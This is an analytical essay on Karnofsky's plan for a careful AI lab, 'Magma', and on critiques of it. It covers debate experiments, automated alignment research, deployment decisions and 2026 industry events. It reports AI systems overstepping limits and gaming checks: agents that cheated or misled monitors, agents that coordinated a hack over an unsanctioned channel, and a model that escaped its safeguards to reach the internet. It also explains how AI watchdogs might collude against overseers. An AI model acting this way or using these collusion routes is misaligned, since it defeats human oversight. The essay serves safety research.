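Siegmann and Lifland did not find the early experiments encouraging. In one, short debates failed to help people answer hard questions about a text. In another, AI-written criticisms helped people notice more flaws in summaries. Karnofsky took the second result as evidence that criticism helps people rate answers more accurately. In their response to his plan, Siegmann and Lifland point out that people can find more flaws without getting better at telling good summaries from bad ones. This matters for Magma because nearly every long piece of research has some flaws.

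In 2023 and 2024, researchers found that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. It helped less when the judge could see the text too, which suggests that part of the benefit came from the debaters finding evidence for the judge. But Magma's staff will often be able to see all the evidence and still not understand it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested something closer to this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong AI proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem and argued for it. A second copy, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker AI saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared this with "consultancy", where only the proposer argued. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, all with answers that a computer could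 check.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in the judge's score from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

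The score gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The two small changes were statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the judge approved 7.3 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers without rejecting noticeably more of the right ones, which is the improvement Magma would want in training.

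These results support Karnofsky's view that one AI can help check another without being cleverer than it, because the critic and the proposer were the same model. But the critic had to be better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge had to check what the critic said. In the two pairings that showed no benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the answer much less often once it had a critic's opinion to summarise.

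Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the critic's first statement. Magma might therefore get most of the benefit just by asking one AI for an answer and another for a criticism. But the researchers tested only five pairings and do not know whether the results apply to work that a computer can't check, such as much of alignment research.

### People as judges

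Karnofsky's scheme ultimately relies on people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in which 507 people judged debates between current AIs. The debates were about scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements, one true and one false, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each person chose between the statements before and after reading one debate. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic.

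Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for an assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. The debate result is encouraging because two equally capable AIs moved people towards the truth on subjects they did not know. But tossing a coin would be right half the time, so 57.6% is poor accuracy for deciding whether an AI is dangerous.

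Combining people's verdicts by weighted voting did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also tested whether people who had read one debate would do better on a related question. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they describe as a transfer of the benefit, but the change was not statistically significant. Magma could not assume that a judge who had corrected one mistake would avoid a similar one next time.

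The results for AI judges, which companies hope to use for most of this work, were mixed. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help. When the judges on a panel were all alike, outnumbered judges abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The pattern reversed when the judges were different, so Magma should be cautious about treating copies of one AI as independent judges.

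None of these experiments used AIs trained to win that kind of debate. Training could make them more honest or better at exploiting the judge, and Carro and colleagues cite evidence of both from other 2026 research. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced reward hacking compared with standard training on AI feedback. The evidence for debate is better than when Siegmann and Lifland wrote. It supports using debate as one source of help for a judge who also investigates, but not yet trusting the debate's verdict.

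### When AIs might cooperate against Magma

An AI checker is useless, however capable, if it would rather help the AI it is checking. Siegmann and Lifland distinguish two kinds of goal to explain when this might happen. An AI with an indexical goal wants something for itself, such as to own as many paperclips as possible. An AI with a non-indexical goal wants the world to be a certain way, such as to contain as many paperclips as possible, whoever owns them.

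Suppose the watchdog and the research AI are copies with the same non-indexical goal, meaning that neither cares which copy achieves it. If the research AI has a good plan for filling the world with paperclips, the watchdog may prefer to give up its reward and let the plan succeed. If each copy instead wants to own the paperclips itself, the watchdog has less reason to give up its reward. The two might still agree to share the proceeds, but each would have to expect the other to keep the deal.

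A copy of Magma's research AI may be the best at recognising its tricks, but is also the most likely to share its goals. Karnofsky would use a variety of AIs, including more limited ones, so that a deceptive AI would have to fool or win over several quite different systems. Siegmann and Lifland also favour AIs with different abilities, designs and incentives, because they should be less able to predict one another. Short-sighted AIs would give less weight to rewards that another AI promised to deliver later.

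Magma could also make the watchdogs compete. Siegmann and Lifland suggest dividing a fixed reward of 1 among the watchdogs in proportion to the number of flaws each reports. If two watchdogs report three flaws each, each gets ½. If they agree to report only one each, each still gets ½, so they gain nothing by agreeing, and either could get ¾ by reporting all three. This works only if the watchdogs care about the reward, and it encourages them to invent flaws, so Magma would still need its random investigations.

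As another precaution, Magma could shut the AIs down after each interaction and limit how they can communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face over several days. Magma should therefore not assume that its AIs will use only the channels it gives them.

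Similar AIs might cooperate without exchanging any messages. One copy might reason that the other will think exactly as it does, so if it keeps quiet, the other will too. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, in which an AI treats its own choice as evidence about what others will choose. An AI that follows causal decision theory considers only what its choice will cause, so this argument for keeping quiet would not persuade it. Siegmann and Lifland disagree with each other about which way advanced AIs would reason.

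In their worst case, the AIs have non-indexical goals and reason evidentially even about AIs unlike themselves. The only promising way they found to prevent cooperation in that case was to make the AIs less capable. They call their analysis a shallow overview. It assumes that AIs consistently pursue fixed goals, so it may not apply to AIs that act on a collection of habits, as many people do.

### Paying an AI to reveal itself

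An AI might even cooperate with AIs that do not exist yet, by behaving well in tests so that Magma trusts its successors. To discourage this, Karnofsky suggests that Magma could commit to spending $10 million on running a virtual environment and then shutting it down, whether or not the AI took over the environment. An AI with aims of its own could take over and use the $10 million for them. If it held back, it would be gambling that some distant future AI would reward it.

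Karnofsky compares this to people who are about to build a wonderful civilisation across the galaxy when they learn they are in a simulation. Their programmers want to know whether they will stay on Earth. They could stay, hoping the programmers will one day release something like them into the real world, but he thinks they would probably build the civilisation anyway.

Lifland doesn't think this tells us what a very advanced AI would do. If the point is that people would act irrationally, AIs need not make the same mistake. If the point is that building would be rational, he would like to see a calculation of the expected value. A crude one favours Lifland. Suppose the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, and that a successful takeover by a later AI would give its goals control of $1 trillion. It should hold back if it thinks doing so raises the chance of that takeover by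 more than

$10 million ÷ $1 trillion = 1 in 100,000

An AI would not accept this gamble if it wanted something only for itself or only in the near future, or if $10 million could almost fully satisfy its aims. Karnofsky's offer might therefore expose many misaligned AIs but miss the ambitious, patient ones that Magma has most reason to fear.

### Checks that work until they are needed most

Both problems could get worse as AI improves. Karnofsky imagines AIs that coordinate so well that using one to supervise another is hopeless, or that reason with concepts people could not learn in centuries. Checks that worked on earlier AIs might then fail without anybody noticing.

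Elasky and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that larger models were better critics, but that their own work was also harder to criticise. Magma can upgrade the AIs that do the checking along with its other AIs, but it can't upgrade the people who judge between them. In 2025, Engels and colleagues measured oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden faults in code. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen AI, but the success rate fell in every game as the overseen AI became stronger.

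Karnofsky replies that the checks might only need to keep AIs of roughly human ability honest for long enough to do a great deal of alignment research. So it matters how much useful research such AIs can do, and whether Magma can tell if they have done it well.

### What automated researchers have achieved

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this kind of research to teams of five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each team tried to reduce one failure, such as deception, flattery or power seeking, in a small language model. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method and tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip. It then shared the result with the others and tried again, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours.

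The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour it closed:

(new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test would have closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to improve results on several tests at once, because the overall score fell to zero if any test showed no improvement. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

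The agents made all ten failures they worked on less common, without eliminating them. Their leading methods also improved results on tests the agents had not seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison, because the people could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' best method was also chosen from roughly 150 scored methods, so luck probably inflated its score. The result shows that agents can search through many ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour each compared with $150 for a person, but not that they have better ideas. Still, starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their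 results.

The study also used two AI monitors, both running the same model as the agents. One read the code before each run, and the other looked for cheating afterwards. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer, for example by disguising a forbidden plan. None of the 39 attempts became a method that the researchers reported. This is mildly encouraging for the idea that a model can catch cheating by its own copies, although nobody knows how many cases the monitors missed. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

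In an early experiment that resembles Magma's plan more closely, Claude Sonnet 5 devised safety training for an unfinished version of the somewhat more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit, while the released model, which had received Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the model's score on that same audit, so the result is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere than results from the tests that the other agents never saw.

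### Research that nobody can easily score

In all of these experiments, the researchers already knew which failures they wanted to reduce and had a way to measure them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research lacks such measures. An AI doing this research might make systematic errors that neither it nor the staff notice, even if it doesn't intend sabotage. Magma would then wrongly believe it had aligned its next model. A watchdog trained in much the same way could easily make the same mistake.

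Finding better ways to supervise AIs is an example of this harder research, and Chen and colleagues chose their tasks partly to avoid it. They also expect alignment research to slow down when a failure appears only after an AI has worked for days. Their agents could test an idea in half an hour. If each test took two days, Magma could do only about 180 tests in a row during a one-year lead. It could run many in parallel, but tests running at the same time couldn't build on each other's results.

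## Deciding whether to deploy, wait or warn others

Even if Magma's tests go well, its staff won't be certain that their AI is safe, and a rival will eventually build something similar. This is the deployment problem, which Karnofsky compares to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could kill all the racers. A careful company has to move fast enough that careless ones can't overpower it, but slowly enough to avoid setting off a mine itself.

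Karnofsky divides the scenario into three phases:

- At first, nobody has an AI that is both transformative and reliably safe.
- Then Magma has one, but careless developers could still deploy a dangerous AI.
- Eventually there is little danger from misaligned AI anywhere, and the main risks come from people who use obedient AIs for bad ends.

Karnofsky expects the boundaries to be fuzzy. He also avoids saying that Magma "solves" alignment at some point, because he expects each more capable system to bring new alignment problems.

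Magma faces these decisions alongside IAIA, Karnofsky's hypothetical International AI Agency, whose name is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's. IAIA could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty organisation. Karnofsky mostly imagines an agency with few fixed rules, excellent staff and a very good reputation. Governments follow its recommendations by default because they find them well argued. A legislature might also authorise its government in advance to act quickly on IAIA's advice.

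### Before anyone has a safe system

Magma spends most of this period on alignment, but it also needs extremely good security. It has to stop its own AI from exploiting weaknesses in its computers and stop other people from stealing the AI's weights, the numbers that training produces. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky pointed out that someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to train it, and can then train it further. One theft could therefore eliminate Magma's lead and let someone else remove the model's safeguards.

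IAIA tries to get other projects to behave like Magma. Ideally it knows how close each major project is to transformative AI and what safety tests each one runs. If it has no legal powers, it depends on companies agreeing to give it access. It can offer them something in return, such as an endorsement that helps them recruit. Sellers of computing power might also favour the companies it endorses. With more authority, it could have a company penalised or closed for failing to take precautions.

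Karnofsky also speculates about chips that would let outsiders see how heavily a company is using them, or even switch them off. Rivals could give each other this access, much as countries that signed the Open Skies Treaty let each other's surveillance planes fly over their territory.

In 2022, Karnofsky thought people should already be working out how to monitor AI projects and training experts to do it, but he didn't think it was time to push for a regulator.

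### Whom to warn and what to tell them

Magma can help everyone by publishing what it learns about the danger. It might demonstrate that an AI manipulates its supervisors, or report that an AI did not exploit a security hole when people had expected it to. It could also explain which alignment methods worked, and train other companies' staff to use them.

Sharing other information would make a catastrophe more likely. If Magma published the weights of a powerful model it hadn't managed to align, a careless company could deploy that model with little further effort. Karnofsky therefore recommends selective information sharing, which means deciding case by case who should learn what.

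The hardest facts to decide whether to share are those that would help both people who need protection and Magma's rivals. Suppose Magma's AI breaks into a copy of a bank's computer system during a test. If Magma reports this, banks can improve their security, but rivals learn that such an AI is possible and roughly how long it took to build. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic disclosed on 30 November 2026 that its unreleased models had helped develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, which underlies two major security standards. People who rely on those standards would want to know this, as would anyone trying to judge how far Anthropic had got.

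Karnofsky would share such facts with cautious companies but not necessarily with careless ones or the public. To do this, a company needs legal agreements that let it share secrets with competitors, and internal rules that stop news of an exciting new ability from spreading and attracting more people to the race. He doesn't say how Magma should decide which companies are cautious. This gap matters because companies that want Magma's secrets have good reason to seem cautious, and Magma may find a rival's intentions almost as hard to judge as an AI's.

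Warnings to governments can backfire too. A minister who hears that AI will soon be powerful enough to threaten everyone may conclude that her country should deploy it first. Karnofsky suggests that companies get to know the relevant officials long before they have anything alarming to tell them.

### Deals between rivals

Magma could reduce the pressure to hurry by making deals with its competitors, ranging from limited information-sharing agreements to a merger. If a rival owned part of Magma, it would profit from Magma's success and have less reason to overtake it. Karnofsky thinks such deals will become easier once one company is clearly ahead. In 2022, it seemed to him that companies disagreed wildly about who would matter in the end, and a company that expects to win has little reason to settle for a share.

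In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky strongly rejected the common description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would like everyone to slow down, but each gains by racing whatever the others do. An enforceable deal to slow down together would solve a prisoner's dilemma, but it wouldn't appeal to companies that don't want everyone to slow down. If there are such companies, Magma would have to change their minds or persuade governments to restrain them.

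Real AI companies have begun to cooperate a little. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a deal to test each other's systems, according to the headline of The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*.

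Competition law may limit how far AI companies can coordinate. Lehane said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no exemption from it to work together on safety, according to Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*, which cites Bloomberg. An agreement to slow down is legally riskier, because competitors who agree to hold back products can look like a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News' Chinese-language article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Magma might therefore easily agree with its competitors on how to test AIs but need a government's help to agree on when to stop building them.

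### Deploying whichever AI is most aligned

Siegmann and Lifland take cooperation further than Karnofsky does. In their alternative plan, the leading companies sign an agreement to deploy whichever AI proves most aligned. Magma would help other careful companies align their AIs, and it might shelve its own AI. They present the plan as an extension of Karnofsky's and think he probably wouldn't object.

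The main argument is that alignment depends partly on luck. One company may bet on a research idea that fails while another, with a smaller safety budget, bets on one that works. Suppose Magma starts with a 10% chance of building an AI that people could trust with the future, and its rival has a 4% chance. Magma then tests its AI. There is a 60% chance that the results lower its estimate to 2%, and a 40% chance that they raise it to 22%. The average is still 10%, but in most cases Magma ends up with less confidence in its own AI than in its rival's.

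They also give a toy model in which each company's alignment is a number, equally likely to fall anywhere within σ of the company's effort, n. If a company's AI plays the pivotal role, the value of the future is that company's alignment raised to the power m. They set Magma's effort at 1, its rival's at 0.75, σ at 0.5 and m at 2.

The rival's alignment then lies somewhere between 0.25 and 1.25, and the expected value of relying on its AI is the average of x² over that range:

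∫ x² dx from 0.25 to 1.25 = (1.25³ − 0.25³)/3 ≈ 0.646

Magma tests its own AI and gets a result t, which could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. The test has a precision of 2, meaning that it halves the remaining uncertainty, so the true value now lies within 0.25 of t. The expected value of relying on Magma's AI is

∫ 2x² dx from t − 0.25 to t + 0.25 = t² + 0.25²/3 ≈ t² + 0.021

Magma is indifferent between the two AIs when t² = 0.625, or t ≈ 0.791. Test results are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, so the chance of a result below 0.791 is about 29%. Siegmann and Lifland give 0.798 and 30%, apparently because of a small arithmetic error.

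So even a company that tries a third harder than its rival would prefer the rival's AI more than a quarter of the time. But in the model, the freedom to choose the rival's AI raises the expected value of the future by only about 5%, because Magma switches mainly when neither AI looks very good. If the companies test both AIs equally well before choosing, the gain is about 11%. Mutual testing therefore seems at least as important as the promise to step aside.

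Squaring the alignment score makes the model reward uncertainty. If Magma knew that its rival's alignment was exactly 0.75, the rival's AI would be worth 0.563, but because the alignment could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.25, the AI is worth 0.646. The model therefore values an AI more highly for being untested, which seems backwards when a badly aligned AI could kill everyone. The model also lets the test results vary as widely as Magma's original beliefs, even though the test leaves some uncertainty. A more consistent test would tell Magma only whether its AI was in the upper or lower half of the original range. Magma would then prefer the rival's AI half the time. The 29% figure is best read as an illustration that a leader could often have reason to step aside.

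The companies would first have to agree on a measure of alignment, and models that recognise tests make every such measure doubtful. Even capability is hard to compare. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed tracking models' intelligence using perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that companies calculate perplexity differently, UA.News reports.

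Siegmann and Lifland expect decision-makers to find it hard to resist the prestige of deploying the first transformative AI. They suggest trying to make it prestigious to hold back a dangerous model too.

### Once Magma has a safe system

If Magma becomes confident in one of its AIs, it can use that AI to reduce the risk from other developers' AIs. Magma can sell or give away the alignment methods and security tools that the AI helps develop. IAIA could then raise its standards, perhaps by requiring any AI above a certain level of ability to do at least as well on alignment tests as one trained with the best known methods.

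Selling the use of safe AIs would help as well, because a misaligned AI trying to earn money or gain influence would have to compete with safe AIs already doing the work. Magma might offer its products only in countries that let IAIA inspect their AI projects, which would give governments a reason to accept inspections.

Karnofsky hopes these advantages will reinforce one another. Customers and governments would prefer AIs with a record of safety, so those AIs would attract more money and computing power. Magma would use the proceeds and the AIs themselves to stay ahead. The world would contain some dangerous AIs but many more safe ones to keep them in check. He told 80,000 Hours that this would resemble today's world, where plenty of people are evil but law-abiding people outnumber them.

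He also explains how this could fail. Magma's alignment methods might stop working on more capable systems, so that its safe AIs fall behind. Careless developers might spend more. Attack might also be so much easier than defence that a few dangerous AIs could cause a catastrophe even if safe ones had several times their resources. For example, a defender might have to protect every city from a new virus, while an attacker has to release it in only one.

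Lifland thinks attackers probably have the advantage. He is fairly pessimistic about Magma keeping the danger low for very many years, although he thinks it might do so for up to a few. He adds that even a few years could be valuable, because AIs might do the equivalent of thousands or even millions of years of human alignment research in that time.

### Last resorts

Magma and IAIA may come to believe that only force can prevent a catastrophe. IAIA might then recommend that governments suppress dangerous AI development around the world, as they have restricted nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals. Karnofsky says the means could include cyberattacks and credible threats of military action. Governments might use Magma's AIs to detect violations or to develop weapons that make the threats credible.

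Karnofsky can also imagine Magma deploying an AI that it knows might cause a catastrophe, because it expects somebody else to deploy a worse one. He calls this a true last resort. Simple arithmetic suggests that it is harder to justify than it first appears.

Let a be the chance that Magma's AI causes a catastrophe if Magma deploys it. Let r be the chance that another company's AI causes one if Magma waits, and s the chance that another company's AI still causes one if Magma deploys its own without disaster. Deploying is safer than waiting only if

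a + (1 − a)s < r

Suppose the risk from others' AI is 40% if Magma waits (r), and the risk from Magma's own AI is 20% if it deploys (a). Whether Magma should deploy depends on how far its AI would lower the risk from others. If that risk falls only to 30%, the total risk is 20% + 80% × 30% = 44%, which is more than 40%, so Magma should wait. If it falls to 10%, the total is 28%, and Magma should deploy. Magma therefore needs evidence that its AI would stop other dangerous AIs, as well as evidence that it is safer than they are.

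Karnofsky wants a high bar for this decision, because any company may be biased towards thinking the world is better off if it acts first. Such a company would tend to overestimate r and underestimate a and s. Magma's staff would also have to make these estimates in a hurry, possibly with advice from the AI whose release they were considering.

### When misalignment is no longer the main danger

If all this works, many people will have powerful AIs that do what their users want. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he would still find such a world very scary and would keep working on AI full time. Whoever leads in AI, or takes the fewest precautions, could gain enormous power, and that person or government might not have good values.

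If several groups try to take over the world and keep control permanently, Karnofsky suggests that Magma could help a beneficial coalition dominate world affairs and lobby it to govern well, while IAIA might try to broker a settlement in which different parties govern different regions. If existing governments mostly respect each other's borders, he would prefer companies to develop technology that makes people more capable and more concerned for the good of all beings.

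Magma would have to start preventing misuse earlier. It could train its AIs to refuse dangerous requests, with different limits for different users, just as a background check determines which weapons a person may buy. But an AI researcher suggested to Karnofsky that others could easily train these refusals away, which is another reason for Magma to guard its weights.

### Assuming that both bodies act well

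Karnofsky assumes throughout that Magma and IAIA are "good actors", meaning that both have good intentions, do what they can to bring about a good future for humanity, and believe this of each other. He assumes this so that he can explore as many strategies as possible, but warns that in reality Magma might keep secrets from IAIA, and IAIA might treat Magma as an opponent.

A lot depends on the assumption that the company has good intentions. A good company that shares information only with cautious rivals is protecting the public, but a bad one could use the same policy to help its friends and keep regulators ignorant. A company might back a coalition for world leadership because the coalition would govern well or because it would favour the company. Outsiders might see the same behaviour and hear the same explanation whatever the motive.

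The assumption also removes a disagreement that may be hard to settle. If Magma thinks its AI is safe and IAIA does not, someone must make the final decision. Karnofsky's IAIA relies mainly on persuasion, which might be enough for a company that already wants to be careful, but probably not for one that thinks it would lose everything by waiting.

Karnofsky acknowledges that careful companies can do harm. He told 80,000 Hours that a company pursuing profit and speed may displace one that would have used the same money and expertise better, and that it leaves everyone else less time to work out what is going on. But a company must care somewhat about success, or it won't have the influence that makes its caution useful. He found it hard to tell from outside whether a company had struck the right balance.

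### How long a lead lasts

Magma can wait only because it has a lead of at least six months. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI measured how long each leading model had stayed at the top of an index combining over 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. The median time at the top was about seven weeks.

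The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times, but Epoch AI counted changes in the leading model, and sometimes the new leader came from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98. OpenAI therefore led for 194 days, slightly longer than the six months Karnofsky assumes.

Other leads were weaker than they look. When Epoch AI published its figures, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had been in first place since 23 April 2026 with a score of 161.3. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, scored 161.0. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score, so Anthropic had more or less caught up in 47 days.

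Careless developers could also use a model that somebody else has published. According to Epoch AI, the best models with downloadable weights have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. So Magma might have only about four months before anyone could run a similar model, even if its closest competitors were as careful as it was.

These figures are only a proxy for Magma's lead. A company may have a model for months before anyone outside can test it, and a rival may have an equally good model that it hasn't released. Benchmarks also don't directly measure whether an AI can automate research. A company whose AI could do so might pull away from rivals that had been only weeks behind by using it to build the next one. Magma would have to decide how much of that advantage to give up to work on safety.

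Siegmann and Lifland suggest another reason why a lead between six months and two years may be unlikely. Magma might have a lead of more than two years if companies cooperate. If they compete, they will probably spy on each other, which could cut its lead to less than six months. The evidence from 2026 fits the competitive case better. A six-month lead seems optimistic but not absurd, though CA23's informed guess for Anthropic is much lower, at less than a month.

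### How cautious companies were in 2026

Karnofsky also assumes that Magma will use its lead to be careful, but the policy he now works on shows how hard this is to promise. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy uses the same reasoning as Karnofsky's argument about inaction risk. This is reasonable for a company that really is safer than its rivals, but if leads usually last about seven weeks, the company may seldom consider itself far enough ahead to pause.

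In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got past security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The company said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard. It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Both decisions are evidence against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. But the pause began only after a model had escaped its restrictions, and OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face that summer. Magma is supposed to find such problems before they do any harm.

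Anthropic's delay in November is closer to the scenario. Chief executive Dario Amodei postponed the first stage of training for the company's next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said no safety incident had prompted the delay. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to working on safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It also began training sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. Smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

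Six weeks is nearly as long as the median lead in Epoch AI's data, so this was a meaningful concession. Whether Anthropic lost its place as a result depends on what its rivals did in the meantime, and they may have had delays too.

Anthropic also introduced a waiting period that resembles Magma's plan on a very small scale. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making AI more capable, but may use it for safety, alignment and security research. Karnofsky had told 80,000 Hours that it matters a great deal what a company uses a very powerful AI for first. But 14 days leaves little time for safety research that depends on slow experiments. Amodei proposed that the law require a longer wait of about 60 to 90 days for models significantly more capable than earlier ones. That is longer than most leads in Epoch AI's data, which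 may be why he wants the requirement to apply to every company.

People disagree about the companies' motives. According to UA.News, the investor and former White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that slowing down suits the companies financially, because each new model costs much more than the last and investors would like to see a profit. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, 11 days before it announced the delay. None of this makes the delay less useful, but a company that slows down when doing so is profitable may not do it again if it would lose money.

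### Rules that bind careless companies

Magma's caution does little good if other companies can ignore it, which is why Karnofsky invented IAIA. Nothing like it existed by the end of 2026. That September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

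Amodei's proposals for American law would come closer. Companies would assess the risks before each new round of training and before using a model internally, and would publicly report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and a regulator could block the release of a dangerous one. Independent experts would work inside the companies with the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies would also be forbidden to train or deploy models above certain levels of ability without matching safeguards, a rule very similar to the one Karnofsky hoped IAIA would enforce. Individual states could pass stricter laws.

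These rules would not cover a careless project in another country, and Amodei leaves the regulator to decide how capable a model must be before they apply. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a similar proposal on the same day. They would let a company move to a higher level of capability only after it has shown it can control the risks at that level. Their first check would be whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. But they did not specify what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

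In 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer wrote *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a plan for another careful company called Magma. This plan relies less on Magma staying ahead. Clymer's Magma scales up its AI aggressively until the AI meaningfully speeds up AI research. Before then, its safety staff mainly prepare by warning people about the risks, getting ready to use AIs for safety research, and building extremely strong security.

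Clymer describes three outcomes that his version of Magma might aim for. It could build AIs that are more capable and trustworthy than its own safety researchers and hand the safety work over to those AIs. It could help bring about a long, coordinated pause. Or it could give up its place at the frontier, which Clymer calls self-destruction.

Karnofsky's Magma tries hard to avoid that last outcome, because it expects less careful companies to take over. But a leading company that gave up its position over safety would be hard to accuse of exaggerating the danger to help its business, so governments might take its warning more seriously. It could do this only once, and it would lose most of its influence over what happened next. Whether the sacrifice was worthwhile would depend on whether governments were ready to act.

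## Estimating a careful lab's chance of success

Lifland estimated a 25% chance that Magma, in the situation Karnofsky describes, avoids an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and Siegmann estimated 56%. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent.

They also gave ranges, 10–50% for Lifland and 42–78% for Siegmann. Each was 90% confident that their forecast would stay within their range after a few months of thinking about the question full time. The ranges overlap only between 42% and 50%, so more thought would probably not have brought them into agreement. They made the forecasts before adjusting for anyone else's opinion.

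Karnofsky gave no number. Siegmann and Lifland quote him as having little sympathy for anyone who puts the chance of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. Lifland guesses that Karnofsky's own estimate is roughly 50%, but the remark would fit 20% or 80% just as well.

### Siegmann's calculation

Siegmann assumes for simplicity that Magma only needs an intent-aligned AI, meaning one that tries to do what its operators want. She then estimates:

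- a 10–60% chance that the AI is intent-aligned by default, without months of extra work;
- a 50% chance that Magma has advanced, useful AI assistants;
- a 50–90% chance that Magma can fix a misaligned AI with those assistants, and a 10% chance without them.

The midpoints of her two ranges are 35% and 70%. Using these, Magma's chance of fixing a misaligned AI is

0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.40

and its overall chance of success is

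0.35 + 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.61

Her own model gives 56%, probably because she used Guesstimate. This software draws many random values from each range, and for positive numbers it normally assumes a lopsided distribution in which low values are more common than high ones. The averages are then about 28% and 68% instead of 35% and 70%. With those averages, Magma has a 39% chance of fixing a misaligned AI, and its total chance of success is 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.39, or 56%.

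Half of that total comes from alignment by default, which requires nothing special from Magma. Siegmann thinks it's possible because alignment might be easy, as it is with obedient dogs, and because AIs might act on habits that carry over well to new situations. But she didn't see intent-alignment in the AI systems of the time, and most training doesn't specifically encourage it. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating suggests that the first objection still applied in 2026.

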